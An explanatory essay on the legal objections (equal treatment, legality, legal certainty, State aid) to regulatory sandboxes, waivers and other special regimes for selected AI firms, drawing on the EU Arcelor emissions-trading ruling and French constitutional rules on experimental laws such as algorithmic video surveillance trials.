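# Equal Treatment and Legality Objections to Special Rules for Selected AI Firms

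## Special rules for selected firms and the legal objections to them

Governments usually give every firm in an industry the same legal duties, but sometimes they give selected firms lighter duties, heavier duties, or terms of their own. The term "special regime" covers any such arrangement. Artificial intelligence lends itself to special regimes, partly because products change faster than legislatures can amend statutes, and partly because only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models.

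A firm disadvantaged by special rules may challenge them in court on four main grounds: that the government treated like cases differently, that no one with the necessary power authorised the difference, that outsiders could not have known about it, and that the state gave a rival a competitive advantage. Courts still accept many special regimes, so the details of each one matter.

### Five forms of special regime

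A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which admitted firms test products with guidance or relief from some rules. In *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, the public law scholar Sofia Ranchordas (2021) writes that a regulator may temporarily offer a limited number of firms a waiver of a requirement, a modified requirement, or bespoke guidance. A firm that receives only guidance has the same duties as everybody else, so a sandbox is not always a special regime in the full sense. Two national AI sandboxes described in Ranchordas's *Experimental Regulations for AI* (2021) differ in this respect. France's data protection regulator helps participants build privacy into their products but exempts nobody from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Its Norwegian counterpart spares participants enforcement measures while they develop a service, although the data protection statute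 still applies to them.

A waiver is an official decision that a specified legal duty does not apply to a named firm, usually for a fixed time. Some regulators instead send a no-action letter, promising not to enforce a duty that still applies. Relief can also go to a whole class of firms. *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products* (Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong, 2021) gives the example of Australia's securities regulator, which let any financial firm that met set requirements test for twelve months unless the regulator objected.

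Tiered obligations are duties that apply only to firms or models above a threshold for a measure such as users, revenue or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). The legislature sets the threshold, and companies can usually work out for themselves whether they exceed it, so no official selects the firms.

An individual licence is a permission addressed to one firm, which may not carry on the activity without it. Many ordinary businesses need licences, but a licensing regime becomes special when the authority writes separate conditions for each holder, so that two companies doing the same thing have different duties.

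A bespoke oversight agreement sets terms of supervision that a government has negotiated with particular companies. It may rest on a statute, a contract, or only both sides' willingness to keep to it, and its text may stay confidential.

Sandboxes and waivers mostly give relief, so firms left out of them complain, while tiers and individual licences mostly add burdens and draw complaints from the firms they cover. Agreements can draw both kinds of complaint, because a company might accept extra testing in return for faster approval, and its rivals might want the faster approval too.

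### Why governments select firms, and why rivals object

Regulators often turn to sandboxes and waivers because they do not know enough to write a good general rule. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, argues that authorities structurally lack knowledge about emerging technologies and where they are heading. She considers experiments most valuable when regulators learn at least as much as firms gain.

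Firms want legal certainty. Philipsen and colleagues point out that legal uncertainty creates financial risk, since a regulator may ban a product that a company launched in a grey area, and the company then loses its investment. Keeping the number of participants small also limits the damage if the product turns out badly. Thresholds spare small firms the fixed costs of compliance and let a regulator with few staff concentrate on the companies that matter most. Agreements are quick because they don't require a new law.

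Rivals have some reason to be suspicious of special rules for selected firms. Philipsen and colleagues draw on a history of Dutch utilities between 1850 and 2000, which found that public regulation hurt innovators more often than it helped them. In the nineteenth century the Dutch king, a major shareholder in the telegraph, enacted measures that made it harder for the telephone to spread. Sandboxes are supposed to favour newcomers, but they also let the state decide which competitors get more leeway.

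The same article identifies who might challenge an experiment. Competitors are the obvious challengers, especially those that never heard of the programme or had no chance to enter. People exposed to the product may object to risks that the regulator and the company agreed on between themselves. Even the favoured firm may sue if the regulator led it to expect permanent market access and then refused it.

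### The four tests

#### Equal treatment

Under EU law, authorities must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, without an objective justification. For complaints about unequal treatment of similar firms, courts apply a three-step test. The test appears in the European Court of Justice's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), a ruling on an emissions trading scheme that covered steelmakers and left out other polluters.

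1. *Are the firms comparable?* Judges answer this by looking at the subject and purpose of the measure that draws the line. Two firms can be comparable for one law and not for another. Whether they compete with each other is not decisive.
2. *Does the measure treat them differently, to the disadvantage of one?* An extra legal duty is enough, even if the firm cannot show that it lost money.
3. *Is there an objective and proportionate reason?* The difference must relate to a lawful aim of the legislation and be proportionate to it, meaning that it suits the aim and goes no further than necessary. Where the EU legislature drew the line, the legislature has to produce the evidence.

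Disputes over special regimes are most likely to be decided at the third step. The Court gives lawmakers wide discretion when they set up a new and complex scheme, but they must still base their choices on objective criteria.

American courts ask much less of the government. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an economic classification that neither follows suspect lines, such as race, nor infringes a fundamental right survives if any reasonably conceivable facts could give it a rational basis. The legislators need not have had that reason in mind. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, called this standard, known as rational-basis review, "tantamount to no review at all".

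A single firm can also bring a class-of-one claim under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). It must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. The Court limited these claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), reasoning that they suit cases where judges can see a departure from a clear standard but are a poor fit for discretionary, individual judgements.

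#### Legality

The principle of legality requires public authorities to have a legal basis for what they do. A judge reviewing a special regime first asks whether parliament, the regulator or some international body made the duty that the regime sets aside. The judge then looks for a power to depart from that duty and checks that the authority stayed within that power. A regulator can often relax its own rules, but it normally needs statutory authority to relax a statute. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which launched the first regulatory sandbox, accordingly offers to waive or modify only rules within its own competence.

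Ranchordas argues that when a government sets existing provisions aside for an experiment, such as one with AI in health care, a statute or European regulation should state the conditions, which provisions officials may disapply, who may do it and for how long. It would have been hard for many financial sandboxes to meet that standard. Philipsen and colleagues found no explicit parliamentary authorisation for the sandboxes they examined. Executive agencies had relied on discretionary powers that lawmakers had almost never granted with experiments in mind. The EU's AI Act, adopted later, does give AI sandboxes an explicit legal basis.

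#### Legal certainty

Rules should be clear, public and foreseeable to those they bind. For a special regime, the questions are whether the authority published the special rule and how firms could qualify for it, and whether a firm outside the regime could have worked out which rules applied to its own products. A court may also ask whether the authority created expectations that it later failed to meet.

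Temporary rules can still satisfy legal certainty. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that legal certainty cannot require legislation never to change, and that some gradual or temporary uncertainty may be needed if laws are to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run. Her argument is stronger for an experiment with published limits than for one the regulator conducts in private. Regulators have differed in how much they disclose. When Philipsen and colleagues wrote, the British financial regulator published the names of firms in each sandbox cohort, while the Dutch financial regulators had declared that their confidentiality duties covered such decisions.

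#### Competition law

The question is whether the state gave the selected firms a selective advantage over their rivals. The main EU instrument is the ban on State aid in Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Flynn and Derenne (2020) divide State aid into five elements: an advantage to an undertaking (roughly, any business), selectivity, a transfer of state resources for which the state is responsible, a risk of distorted competition, and an effect on trade between member states. All five must be present.

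A lighter regulatory burden can count as an advantage under EU State aid law. According to Lexxion's *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*, a commentary on the European Commission's guidance, an advantage arises when state intervention reduces costs that a firm would normally bear, including costs imposed by law. The requirement that aid come from state resources is much harder to meet when a government only relaxes a rule. The United States has no general counterpart to State aid control, so a rival there has to rely mainly on equal protection and arguments about the agency's powers.

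### The argument over experimental legislation

Much of the scholarship concerns special regimes that are justified as experiments. Experimental legislation is temporary law that applies a different rule to a limited group so that the government can assess the effects. Ranchordas describes two versions. In experimentation by derogation, a statute allows secondary legislation to suspend certain provisions for a group or region over a set period, while everyone else stays under the existing rules. In experimentation by devolution, a higher level of government gives power to several lower ones, and each may try its own solution. Special rules for selected companies are a form of experimentation by derogation.

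Ranchordas (2013), in *The whys and woes of experimental legislation*, argued that legislators should routinely use experimental laws because they produce evidence on a small scale before a government commits the whole country. In the 1980s and 1990s, many lawyers thought such experiments contrary to legal certainty, proportionality and equal treatment. In 2021, she answered the equality objection by arguing that different treatment is part of the method, since a government that applies the new rule to everybody has nothing to compare it with. She finds the difference fully justified if the experiment has clear objectives, a representative sample and a fixed, reasonable period, and if it differentiates no more than strictly necessary. She draws support from the Advocate General, the Court's legal adviser, in the emissions trading case.

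These conditions are demanding, and her evidence suggests that governments often fail to meet them. She reports a 2019 study by the French Council of State, which found experiments with unclear or contradictory objectives, badly chosen samples, and results that officials extended to everyone before any evaluation. If the promise of learning justifies the inequality, an experiment from which nobody can learn loses that justification. Sandboxes have a particular problem with sampling. Regulators admit firms because their products are innovative and suit the programme. This is a sensible way to choose participants, but it makes the results a poor guide to what would happen if the relaxed rule applied to the whole market.

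Philipsen and colleagues disagree with bodies such as the Flemish social and economic council and Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, which they say reject experiments in principle as a violation of equality. They propose six conditions for making experiments "legally resilient", meaning able to withstand a legal attack.

1. The authority makes sure that it has the power to run the experiment in the form it wants, and reads its legal basis restrictively.
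2. Before the test begins, the authority and the firm settle who is responsible for what. They think through several possible outcomes, including the worst.
3. The firm learns in advance what counts as success, whether the test can go on longer, and that a good result is no promise of market access. A refusal after a successful test still needs proper reasons.
4. The test lasts no longer, and exposes no more people, than its purpose requires. The authority announces that it is allowing experiments, and the people involved should know and be able to withdraw.
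5. Competitors can see who is eligible, the selection criteria and the procedure. The authority admits as many firms as it reasonably can, perhaps in batches.
6. Everyone knows in advance who pays for damage. The authority monitors the test closely, and the firm supplies an exit plan.

They borrow the fifth condition from EU law on scarce permits, arguing that a place in an experiment is a similar scarce right. Where only a few authorisations are available, the EU's services directive calls for a transparent and impartial selection procedure. The authorisations must not last excessively long or renew automatically, and the previous holder must not get an advantage.

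They acknowledge that the conditions do not abolish inequality. In their summary of what an authority should do when granting permission, they deliberately leave the entry for equality blank, because unequal treatment is essential to such a permission. They think it is justifiable as long as the consequences stay limited and no competitor gains an irreversible advantage. They also concede that further research must show whether their optimism survives concrete challenges.

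Philipsen and colleagues disagree with Ranchordas about proportionality. As they read her, an advance proportionality test should determine whether an experiment may go ahead. They expect such a test to paralyse regulators if it is the only tool, because many of the risks and benefits can't be seen until the experiment starts. They prefer time limits, insurance, exit plans and openness. Their argument is persuasive for a new payment app, but less so when the relaxed rule is a safety check on a powerful AI model, because insurance pays out only after the harm and an exit plan may come too late. They seem aware of this problem, since they would reserve general, rulebook-style permissions for experiments with less serious or less irreversible risks.

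Scholars also disagree about which firms sandboxes should admit. Philipsen and colleagues want access to be as wide as possible. Ruschemeier holds that equal treatment prohibits the one-sided privileging of certain actors, and she would bar major technology companies from sandboxes and restrict other well-resourced firms, so that the programmes help to reduce the dominance of a few global players. Her proposal is itself a rule for selected firms, so it would also need an objective reason. The market power of the excluded companies is a plausible one if the programme's stated aims include opening up the market.

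### One audit exemption under the four tests

Suppose the law requires an independent audit before any developer releases a model above a certain capability level. Two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models ready. The regulator excuses Alder from the audit for twelve months. Birch must still find an auditor, pay for the work and wait for the result.

Under the EU equal treatment test, the two developers are comparable whatever their size or nationality, because the audit exists to catch dangerous capabilities before release and their models are equally capable. They are treated differently, because Birch has a legal duty that Alder does not. Whether the rule passes the test then depends on the reason for that difference.

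The exemption probably fails if Alder got it because it asked first or because the minister wants a national champion, since neither reason relates to the audit's purpose. The case is stronger if the exemption is a trial of whether continuous monitoring after release could replace the audit, the regulator invited applications under published criteria, and Alder agreed to be monitored. Birch could still reasonably object that comparing one developer with one other cannot separate the effect of the rule from ordinary differences between the two companies, so the regulator may learn little. It could also object that developers release new models several times a year, so a twelve-month lead may be hard to reverse. A shorter exemption, or one that Birch could join in a second batch, would be much easier to defend.

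In the United States, Birch would almost certainly lose if the legislature had written the exemption, since a wish to test a different approach is a conceivable reason for it. If the regulator had granted the exemption individually, Birch could try a class-of-one claim. The audit rule provides the clear standard that such claims need, but broad discretion to grant waivers would weaken the claim. The claim would also be weaker if twenty other developers had to undergo the audit, because officials would then have singled out Alder rather than Birch.

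Whether the exemption is legal depends on where the audit duty comes from. If the duty is in a statute that gives the regulator no power to make exceptions, the exemption is unlawful, however good the reasons for it. If the regulator wrote the duty itself and may modify its own rules, the exemption is much more likely to be lawful. With a no-action letter, Alder would still be breaking the law. The regulator would only have promised not to act, and an injured customer might still sue. Winning on this ground may also disappoint Birch, because Alder would probably have to undergo the audit while Birch's own duty stayed the same.

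The strength of Birch's legal certainty objection depends mainly on when it learned of the exemption. Birch has a strong complaint if it read about the exemption in the press on the day Alder released its model, but it has little reason to complain of surprise if the regulator published the criteria and application procedure beforehand. Alder needs certainty too, so its permission should state whether a model released in month eleven must undergo an audit in month thirteen.

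The regulator has relieved Alder alone of a normal cost, but a State aid claim probably fails if developers pay private auditors, because the exemption then costs the state nothing and so involves no state resources. The claim is more plausible if a public body carries out the audits and charges a fee, because the state then gives up income it would otherwise have collected. The head start is probably worth far more to Alder than the fee, and is the hardest part of the advantage to challenge under State aid law.

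If the legislature had instead put a revenue threshold in the audit law and Alder fell below it, Birch would have very little basis for objecting on grounds of legality or legal certainty, because the difference in treatment would come from a statute that anyone could read. Birch would be left to argue that a developer's revenue is a poor indicator of what its model can do, and in the EU the legislature would have to justify using revenue as the criterion.

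## The EU emissions trading case: when a partial trial may treat firms unequally

The European Court of Justice set out its three-step test in a dispute about climate policy. Steel companies complained that EU law made them account for their carbon dioxide emissions but did not require the same of other industries. The court had to decide whether a legislature may start a new scheme with some industries and leave comparable ones out.

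### How the steelmakers reached Luxembourg

In 2003 the EU adopted a directive creating a market in greenhouse gas allowances. From January 2005, anyone running a listed type of installation needed a permit to emit carbon dioxide and had to surrender enough allowances each year to cover the installation's emissions. Governments handed out at least 95% of the allowances free for the first three years. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the surplus, while one that emitted more had to buy allowances. The directive set a penalty of €100 for each excess tonne, and operators who paid it still had to make up the shortfall.

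The list covered energy, iron and steel, minerals, and pulp and paper. It left out the chemical sector, including plastics, and non-ferrous metals, including aluminium. Firms in those sectors came under the scheme only if they ran large combustion plants.

Plastics and aluminium can replace steel in some products, so Arcelor and other steel companies thought that leaving those materials out of the scheme gave their competitors an advantage. In July 2005 they asked the French government to repeal the part of a 2004 decree that applied the scheme to steel. When the government did not reply, the companies treated its silence as a refusal and challenged it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

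The decree had copied the directive's list word for word, and the directive did not let a member state remove a sector. Striking down the decree under the French constitution would have put France in breach of EU law. *Les grands arrêts de la jurisprudence administrative* (Long, Weil and colleagues, 2009), an annotated collection of leading French rulings, describes how the Conseil d'État dealt with this in its decision of February 2007. When a decree carries out precise and unconditional provisions of a directive, the French judges look for a general principle of EU law that protects the constitutional right just as effectively. If they find one, they test the directive against it and send any serious doubt to the EU Court of Justice. If they find none, they apply the constitution themselves.

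Most of the companies' arguments failed at this stage. The Conseil d'État held that being in the scheme did not by itself infringe their property rights or freedom to do business, since any harm would come from the cuts that the national allocation plan required. It also held that not knowing the future price of allowances did not breach legal certainty. The companies argued that steel differed from the other industries in the scheme and so deserved different rules, but this failed because the French constitutional principle of equality, unlike the EU one, does not require different rules for different situations.

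The Conseil d'État thought the argument about plastics and aluminium raised a doubt serious enough to refer. It accepted that those sectors' smaller share of emissions and the wish to introduce the scheme gradually might explain the difference in treatment.

### Comparable sectors, unequal duties

The European Court of Justice found the steel, chemicals and non-ferrous metals sectors comparable in light of the directive's purpose. All greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to dangerous climate change, and any industry that emits them can take part in a market for allowances. Differences between industries help such a market, because firms that can cut emissions cheaply can sell allowances to firms that can't. The steelmakers had based much of their case on competition between the sectors, but this did not help them on the question of comparability. The quantity each sector emitted was not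 essential to that question either, though it became very important later.

The EU institutions argued that steel had suffered no disadvantage. They said Europe still had to meet its international climate commitments, so the excluded sectors would have to cut emissions by other and probably more expensive means. The Court rejected this argument because steelmakers had to hold permits and surrender allowances or face a fine, and EU law put no equivalent duty on the excluded sectors. National measures that EU law did not determine could not make up for the difference.

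### How the figures carried the justification

At the third step, the legislature had to show an objective reason for the distinction it had made. Its main evidence was a 2001 economic study, which gave the following direct carbon dioxide emissions for 1990.

| Sector | Emissions (million tonnes) | In the scheme from 2005? |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 174.8 | Yes |
| Chemicals | 26.2 | No |
| Non-ferrous metals | 16.2 | No |
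| Pulp and paper | 10.6 | Yes |

The scheme already covered about 10,000 installations, which together produced nearly half of the EU's carbon dioxide. The chemical sector had about 34,000 more. Including them all would have more than quadrupled the number of installations while adding emissions equal to about 15% of the steel sector's. The chemical sector was left out mainly because it had so many plants, and the Court accepted that including them would have made the scheme harder to manage and might have disturbed its launch.

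The Court held that non-ferrous metals could be left out at first because steel emitted nearly eleven times as much. It also held that the legislature did not have to count indirect emissions, which matter for aluminium because smelters use a great deal of electricity.

Arcelor cited a European pollution register to argue that 96 chemical installations produced nearly 59% of the sector's emissions, so a threshold could have covered the big polluters without the thousands of small ones. The Court replied that the register counted "facilities", each of which may contain several installations on the same site, so the figures could not show how many installations were responsible. It added that the legislature was free to define the scheme's initial scope by sector and did not have to set an emissions threshold for each one.

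Arcelor also pointed out that the scheme included pulp and paper, which emitted about a third less than non-ferrous metals. This is the most awkward fact in the case for the legislature, because emissions alone cannot explain why the scheme covered paper but not aluminium. The judges recorded the argument but did not answer it in their findings.

### What a step-by-step approach must still satisfy

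When legislators build or restructure a complex system, the Court allows them to proceed in stages and learn from experience. It attached several conditions.

The legislature must choose the first participants by objective criteria based on the technical and scientific information available when it adopts the law, so a good reason first offered during litigation is not enough. This standard is stricter than American rational-basis review.

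The legislature must also weigh all the interests involved. It may impose substantial costs on some firms for an important aim, but its choice must not produce results "manifestly less appropriate" than those of other suitable measures. The word "manifestly" gives the legislature wide latitude to choose a measure that is not the best available.

Finally, the legislature must review the scheme at reasonable intervals, including which sectors it covers. The directive already required the European Commission to report by June 2006, eighteen months after trading began, on whether to add sectors such as chemicals and aluminium. The Commission proposed adding them in January 2008, eleven months before the judgment, so the Court could see that work on closing the gap had begun. The Court found the difference in treatment justified "in the first stage of implementation", which suggests that the same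 exclusion might not have remained lawful indefinitely.

### What became of the ruling

The Court's answer removed the basis for the equality objection to the French decree. The Climate Litigation Database's *Re Société Arcelor Atlantique, Lorraine and Others* lists the French case as denied.

Arcelor had also sued the European Parliament and the Council directly, seeking to annul the directive and obtain damages. The company again pleaded equal treatment, but the General Court dismissed the action in *Arcelor SA v European Parliament* (2010) because, as Courthouse News reported, the directive applied generally and did not target the company. A private firm can challenge EU legislation directly only if the legislation concerns it directly and, in most cases, individually. A steelmaker covered by a general list does not meet that condition, which is why the route through a national court mattered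 so much.

Later cases have relied heavily on the European Court of Justice's 2008 judgment, and the legal database Lexploria lists 302 citations to it. Some cases take only the general formula or the rule on comparability, as in *Kone* (2013), an appeal over cartel fines, and *Feakins* (2014), a dispute about farm payments. *Planta Tabak* (2019) is closer to the subject of special regimes. In that case the Court applied the justification test, allowed the legislature broad discretion, and upheld an EU ban on flavoured tobacco that took effect later for flavours with at least 3% of sales in their product category. Equal treatment now also appears in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but *The Essence of the Fundamental Right to Equal Treatment* (2019) concludes that courts still largely use the older formula.

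### Is the test too lenient?

French lawyers quickly saw that the ruling mattered beyond climate policy. In the title of a 2009 note on the case, Francis Donnat raised the question of how closely the Court should review a scheme introduced as an experiment.

The Court arguably did not look closely enough. In principle, the legislature had to prove its objective criteria. Yet the Court rejected Arcelor's argument that a simple threshold would work because Arcelor's data were not precise enough, and it did not ask the legislature how many chemical installations were large emitters. Together with the silence on pulp and paper, this suggests that a legislature needs a plausible and documented reason for its boundary, but can leave some inconsistencies in it unexplained.

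The Court had reasons for restraint. Nobody had run an emissions market on this scale in the EU before, and a failed launch would have helped neither the climate nor the steel industry. A sector boundary is crude, but firms and regulators can apply it easily. Judges are also badly placed to redesign such a scheme from a few disputed statistics.

In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordás (2021) sets stricter conditions than the Court did, though she does not criticize the judgment. She argues that an experiment's benefits must outweigh the harm of the inequality, and that a government breaches equal treatment, proportionality and transparency if it applies a special rule to a small group without explaining the choice.

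She illustrates this with a Dutch experiment that let universities replace PhD candidates' employment contracts with scholarships. Only the University of Groningen wanted to take part. Its scholarship students felt they were treated worse than colleagues with contracts, and years later it was still unclear whether the scholarships had affected the results.

The emissions scheme would also have been a poor experiment by Ranchordás's standards. Its designers started with the largest emitters because they were easiest to manage, so the first group was not a representative sample. The Court had little need for one, since it mostly accepted the exclusions because a smaller scheme was easier to launch. Ranchordás, by contrast, is concerned with inequality that governments defend as a way of learning something. The Court did mention experience gained in the first stage, but as a reason for extending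 the scheme gradually.

A government should therefore be cautious about citing *Arcelor* to defend a sandbox. The judgment is good authority for phasing in a burden, but the support for experiments that Ranchordás finds in the case comes from the Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the Court.

### A rule that begins with five AI developers

This example extends the reasoning in *Arcelor* to a situation the Court did not consider. Suppose the EU requires independent safety testing before the release of general-purpose AI models. For the first three years, the requirement applies only to the five developers with the most capable models, and one of them challenges the rule in court.

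A selected developer that challenged the rule would probably win the first two steps, comparability and disadvantage. Any developer that might release a dangerous model is comparable in light of the rule's purpose, just as any emitter was under the directive, even if the five selected developers present a much greater risk than the others. The legal duty to undergo testing is a disadvantage whatever it costs, and the legislature could not rebut this by arguing that the other developers had promised to test voluntarily or that some member states had their own testing rules.

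At the third step the legislature could argue that the testing system is new, that there are too few qualified testers, and that the five developers account for most of the danger. The first two reasons are close to those that succeeded in 2008. The third is harder to prove. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the legislature in the emissions case could compare total emissions by sector. AI risk has no common unit, so the legislature would need a substitute measure, perhaps capability test results or the number of users, and evidence from when the law was adopted that the measure was sensible.

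The strength of the administrative burden argument would also depend on which firms were left out. It is strong for excluding hundreds of small developers, which resemble the 34,000 chemical installations, but weak for excluding a sixth company whose model is nearly as capable as the fifth's, since one more company would hardly overwhelm the testers. The legislature also could not argue that the scheme needs a critical mass of participants, because a safety test can work with a single developer, whereas a market needs buyers and sellers.

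How the rule identified the five developers would matter too. The emissions directive listed activities and covered every steel plant above a certain capacity. A published capability threshold that currently covers five developers is much closer to that than a list of five company names, because it will cover a sixth developer once that developer reaches the threshold. A list would also make it easier for the named companies to sue directly in the EU courts.

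Three years without a review would be risky. The emissions scheme had a review date eighteen months after trading began, although it covered industries where plants run for decades. AI models change much faster, so a court could reasonably expect the legislature to review the rules sooner, and to explain its selection if an excluded developer had overtaken one of the five selected firms by then.

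If the rule instead excused only the five developers from testing, *Arcelor* would help the legislature much less. The climate scheme was effective early because it started with the largest emitters, whereas this exemption would remove tests for the most capable developers, where they matter most. The legislature would have to argue that it was learning something from the exemption, and would then find it difficult to avoid Ranchordás's questions about samples, objectives and evaluation.

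## France, Finland and Germany: constitutional conditions for legal experiments

The steelmakers' case concerned a scheme that brought industries under a new duty in stages. National constitutional law often determines whether a legislature may treat people unequally to learn something. France amended its constitution to allow such experiments, while Finland and Germany allow them under their ordinary equality clauses.

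### France's two experiment clauses

Before 2003, a French legislator who wanted to test a rule on part of the population had to overcome the principle that the law is the same for everyone. A 2003 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, called the strict application of this principle the main obstacle to such experiments. The constitutional amendment of 28 March 2003 added two clauses to the constitution to address it.

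Article 37-1 of the French Constitution lets statutes and government regulations contain experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. The fourth paragraph of Article 72 lets local authorities depart from the national rules that govern their own powers, for a limited purpose and time, if a statute or regulation allows it. They may not do so where the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right are at stake.

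The local clause requires much more procedure. Local experiments are governed by an organic law, a special statute that supplements the constitution. The Préfecture de l'Orne, a state office in Normandy, explains in a note comparing the two clauses that this is because citizens need guarantees, particularly of equality, when local authorities depart from national rules. A local experiment can last at most five years. According to an Assemblée nationale report, parliament can extend it by up to three more after an evaluation.

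Few authorities wanted to take part on those terms. In 2021 the law committee of the Assemblée nationale heard that only four local experiments had taken place since 2003. Parliament then let any authority that meets the conditions join by its own decision, whereas the government had previously picked the participants by decree. It also added alternatives to extending a measure to the whole country or dropping it, such as keeping it only in some areas, as long as this respects equality.

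Article 37-1 of the French constitution has no comparable framework. According to *Etude sur la différenciation et les politiques de l'habitat* (2020), a study of regional variation in housing policy, the constitution sets no maximum duration for experiments under this article and lets the authority that runs them set the terms of evaluation. Only the state and bodies under its supervision can use the article to depart from national rules. A special regime for AI companies would therefore normally rest on Article 37-1.

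### What the Conseil constitutionnel requires

The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, can review statutes before they take effect. Its *Décision n° 93-322 DC* (1993) set conditions for experiments ten years before the amendment. The case concerned a law that let universities and other higher education institutions replace much of the 1984 legislation on their governance with their own rules.

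The judges accepted that parliament may allow experiments that depart from its rules, so that it can later adopt better ones. But parliament must define precisely the nature and scope of the experiments and the cases in which they may begin. It must also set the conditions and procedures for evaluating the experiments, after which officials keep, change, generalise or abandon them.

The university law set almost no limits on what the new rules could contain, apart from giving staff and users a vote. A bare majority of an existing university's board could adopt rules that departed from the 1984 legislation, although an ordinary change of its rules needed two thirds. The change counted as approved if the minister did not respond within two months. The minister could order an evaluation after three years but did not have to, and the law did not state the conditions for ending an experiment.

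The Conseil struck down the whole law, not on equality grounds but because parliament had handed over decisions that the constitution reserves to it and had left academic freedom without legal protection. A company that objects to a rival's waiver in France could still argue that parliament delegated too much, because the 2003 amendment created an exception to equality but did not free parliament from the duty to write the essential rules itself.

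The Conseil explained the exception in decision 2004-503 DC, on a decentralisation law of August 2004. Under Article 37-1, parliament may authorise experiments that depart from equality before the law, for a limited purpose and time, with a view to possibly extending them to everyone. It must define their purpose and conditions precisely enough and respect all other constitutional requirements. Because the aim is possible extension, a relaxation that could never sensibly apply to a company's competitors is hard to describe as an experiment.

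### Algorithmic video surveillance

France's best-known AI experiment began with the Paris Olympics. Article 10 of the Olympic Games law of May 2023 let public authorities run software on live footage from security cameras and drones to detect certain events and alert an operator. The government's decree listed eight events, including abandoned objects, crowd surges and people moving against the flow.

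Opposition deputies asked the Conseil constitutionnel to strike the article down. They objected that the trial would last until 31 March 2025, although the Games would end in September 2024, and that the law did not define the events. They also argued that it violated privacy and equality, because it did not rule out discriminatory detection criteria. *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) repeated the 2004 formula and upheld the article with one reservation.

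Most of their reasoning concerned privacy. The Conseil required special safeguards because such software greatly increases the amount and precision of the information the police can extract from camera images, even though it does not change how the cameras collect them. It found these safeguards in the following features of the law.

- Authorities could use the software only at sports, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk to property was not enough.
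- A prefect, the state's representative in each département, had to authorise each use in a reasoned decision stating the place, the grounds and the duration. An authorisation could last one month at most, although the prefect could renew it.
- The software could not use facial recognition or other biometric data, and it could not link its results automatically to other personal data systems.
- An alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution, and humans had to keep control of the system.

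The reservation concerned a provision that the prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation when the conditions for it were no longer met. The Conseil read this as an obligation to end the authorisation immediately.

The judges found the trial's duration constitutional because parliament had fixed an exact end date, and noted that the trial had never been meant for the Games alone. They rejected the equality complaint without separate reasons. They added that, in deciding whether to make the system permanent, parliament would have to act on the evaluation and weigh how well the software prevented harm against its intrusion on privacy. The Conseil could then examine the system again.

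#### Evaluation and extensions

A committee under the senior judge Christian Vigouroux and members of both houses reviewed the trial separately, but the reviews did not settle much. When the law committee of the Assemblée nationale considered a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, it heard that these evaluations had allowed no definitive conclusions. The speaker attributed the difficulties in 2024 partly to lack of time. The Senate's law committee hinted at its own view in the title of its review, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, which goes on to suggest playing "les prolongations", or extra time.

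Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security, but the attempt failed on procedural grounds. The Conseil found in April 2025 that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, with that bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounted in a submission to the court. The original end date had passed by then, so the trial no longer had a legal basis.

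The government tried again with the bill for the 2030 Games, where Article 35 revived the trial. In December 2025, Socialist deputies proposed deleting the article, which they described as a two-year extension, but the committee rejected their proposal (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025, *Amendement n° CL7*). The law renewed the trial until 2027.

A third law, the security law known as RIPOST, extended the trial again. Parliament adopted it in July 2026, and the Conseil upheld most of it on 14 August, as RTL reported in *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that Article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and lets authorities use the software around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. An authorisation can last three months instead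 of one, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature campaigns against the technology, but its worry about the breadth of "risk" has some basis, since prefects had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches.

Each extension had an end date, so each law on its own meets the condition that an experiment be temporary. Together, however, they turn a trial of less than two years into one of about seven. Read literally, the Conseil's 2023 paragraph on evaluation requires parliament to draw consequences from the evidence when it considers making the system permanent, so parliament could avoid that duty by repeatedly extending the trial.

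Supporters can reply that inconclusive results are a reason to test for longer. That is a fair argument for a second trial with the same rules and better measurement, but a weaker one for a trial in new kinds of places, because the earlier results reveal less about the new use. La Quadrature also notes that in September 2026 nobody knew whether the evaluation committee would continue its work. Without a committee or something like it, the trial may not produce the learning that justifies the inequality.

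People who want to challenge a particular deployment have little time to do so. In 2023 the Conseil relied partly on the right to ask an urgent-applications judge to suspend a prefect's order. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL54*, deputies of La France insoumise cited a warning by the Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, that in practice people could not challenge the orders in urgent proceedings. The deputies wanted prefects to publish each order at least a month before use.

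#### Which suppliers benefit

Parliament did not name any AI company in the 2023 law. The deputies complained about unequal treatment of the people being filmed. The state chose its suppliers through public tenders, and Wintics and Videtics were among the winners. A tender is a more open way of choosing firms than an individual waiver, but the winners gain experience with real footage that their rivals cannot easily get. La Quadrature asks whether the same companies will supply the wider trial or whether new ones will enter.

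Veesion sells shops software that looks for suspicious movements by customers. La Quadrature reports that the Conseil d'État and the data protection regulator have declared such products illegal, though shops still install them on a large scale. A bill before the Assemblée nationale would create a separate trial in shops until 31 December 2027. Legislators tried to add the same provisions to the RIPOST law, but a joint committee of the two houses removed them.

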